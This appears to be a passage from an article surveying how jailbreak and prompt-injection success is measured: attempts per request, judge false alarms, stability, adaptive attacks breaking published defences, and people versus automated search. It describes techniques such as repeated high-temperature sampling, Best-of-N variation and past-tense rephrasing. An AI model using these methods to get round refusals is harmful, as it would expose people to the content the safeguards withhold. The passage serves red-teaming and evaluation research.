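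Both figures can be useful. The first measures how often the attack works, and the second measures whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. That attacker would still have to find the one good answer among 1,000 replies, which is easy if the answer is a program they can test by running it, but hard if it is a weapon design. But comparing one attack's first figure with another's second doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical study that compares survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another.

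Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the model's sampling settings, had a reported success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for the automated search by Zou and colleagues. But Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings, while the older attack was allowed one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%.

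The average success rate for a single try can't be converted into the average for many tries, because the result depends on how the chances of success are spread across requests. Suppose a model always answers the same 20 out of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest. The success rate is 20% however often the attacker tries. If the model instead answers every request one time in five, a single try still succeeds 20% of the time, but at least one of 49 tries will almost always succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a shift in this direction when they repeated the Llama experiment at more random settings. The success rate for single replies mostly stayed near 20%, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose.

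Simply repeating a request is a strong competitor to elaborate jailbreaks. Llama 2 7B received the 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, it gave at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of tries, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges and the requests were weak, so the exact gap means little. Still, a new jailbreak should have to beat simple repetition given the same number of tries.

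More tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. JADES had the lowest rate of these false alarms in Mu's second test, at 3.9%. If its errors were independent, and an attack produced 50 harmless replies to each request, all of the kind in that test, the chance of at least one false alarm per request would be 1 − 0.961⁵⁰, or about 86%, and the attack would appear to succeed on most requests even though it had failed on all of them.

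Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered versions of a request, may have benefited from this effect. For one small model, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This adjustment moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

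Judging an attack by a single reply has the opposite problem, because it can miss harmful behaviour. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found more harmful behaviour as they increased the number of replies per prompt from one to five, and suggest that about three replies capture most of it. They used small models and simple rule-based judges, and their advice can't apply to rare failures, because three replies would reveal a one-in-1,000 failure only about 0.3% of the time.

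### What a single rate leaves out

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) keeps the two questions apart by reporting two numbers. For replies y₁ to yₘ with judge scores J, they are

strength = (J(y₁) + … + J(yₘ)) / m

success = the highest of J(y₁), …, J(yₘ).

If one of ten replies scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the attack has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

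Xu and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed measured attacks by success rate alone. They propose also measuring the resources an attack uses, its stability, and how well it works on other models. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, attacks used between about 900 and 444,000 tokens per goal.

To measure stability, they made ten attack prompts for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the results. A lower deviation means a more stable attack. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to disguise requests as ordinary tasks, had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks, at 66.6%. It was also the least stable, with a deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the most stable. But an attack that fails all ten times has a deviation of zero, the same as one that always works, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

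Averages across attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. The 13 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) 16.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.2% for the older GPT-3.5. But one of them, ReNeLLM, succeeded against o1-mini 68.5% of the time, and a real attacker would choose the method that works best. Rando and colleagues argue more generally that developers may have improved models' average resistance while barely changing the worst case.

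### Defences that first looked almost perfect

A low success rate may only mean that the attacker didn't try very hard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had typically tested against a fixed collection of old attacks or a standard search that wasn't adapted to the defence.

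Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks with large computing budgets. Their automated methods try a prompt, score the result, keep what works and change it again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates rose above 90% against most of the defences. On AgentDojo, as few as 1% of fixed attacks had succeeded against two defences that rely on special prompts, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors let through 71% of attacks.

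These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each test largely followed the procedure in the defence's original paper. The attackers also had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as seeing a detector's confidence score. But a defence that works only while attackers know little about it can fail as soon as its design leaks. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't just fooled the judge. They acknowledge that detectors are still useful against less skilled attackers.

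In earlier work on image classifiers, researchers could check for a weak test by removing the limit on how much an attack could change the image. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole image, so if a defence still seems to work, that is a sign that the test is faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that this check doesn't work for language models, because attacks on them already have no limit on the input and still often fail unless people put in a lot of work. When an attack fails, researchers therefore can't easily tell whether the defence is strong or they just didn't search well enough for an attack that works.

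### People and programs

For small-change attacks on images, cheap algorithms that followed the gradient of a simple formula did far better than any person could.

Gradients help much less when a program has to swap whole tokens, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. The search by Zou and colleagues used 256,000 queries to the model, 512 at each of 500 steps, to find a string of 20 tokens. People can instead invent a story, build up to a request over several turns, or guess what a defence overlooks. In one part of the 2025 tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

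It's less clear whether people still lead in late 2026. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the best attacks often come from human experts, though their evidence dates from 2024. Xu and colleagues also concluded in 2026 that attacks were not yet fully automated. However, Boundary Point Jailbreaking and experts with automated tools have both beaten Anthropic's guard classifiers. Neither result directly compares people with programs, but together they suggest that the human lead has narrowed, at least against guard classifiers.

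### Simpler targets

Schwinn and colleagues argue that a typical jailbreak test combines too many uncertain parts. It needs a varied set of harmful requests, an indirect goal for the search and a model to judge the replies. Changing any of these can alter the result. If the judge is a commercial model, its owner may update it between papers. They suggest that some research should use narrower problems, open models and shared leaderboards.

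They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more easily than harm in general. They also suggest scoring a search by how much it raises the probability of an agreeing reply. A third proposal is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when its input contains a hidden trigger. The attacker wins if the model reveals the key, which a program can check by comparing strings. Because the researchers know that a winning input exists, a failed attack means that the search was too weak.

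Schwinn and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, that researchers could make steady progress on hidden keys while real systems became no safer. A real attacker faces a whole system, with filters and monitoring as well as a model, and may succeed in a way that a simple test leaves out. Defences against small changes to images failed when attackers changed the colours. Putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of 2024. People discovered this method, which automated searches had missed.

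The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. The probability of an agreeing reply doesn't reliably indicate harm, because Zhu and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues both found that models often agree and then give a useless answer. The hidden key is a good test of a search method, but finding a secret trigger is very different from getting a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The refused maths problems that Nikolić and colleagues used are closer to a real jailbreak, and a program can still check the answers.
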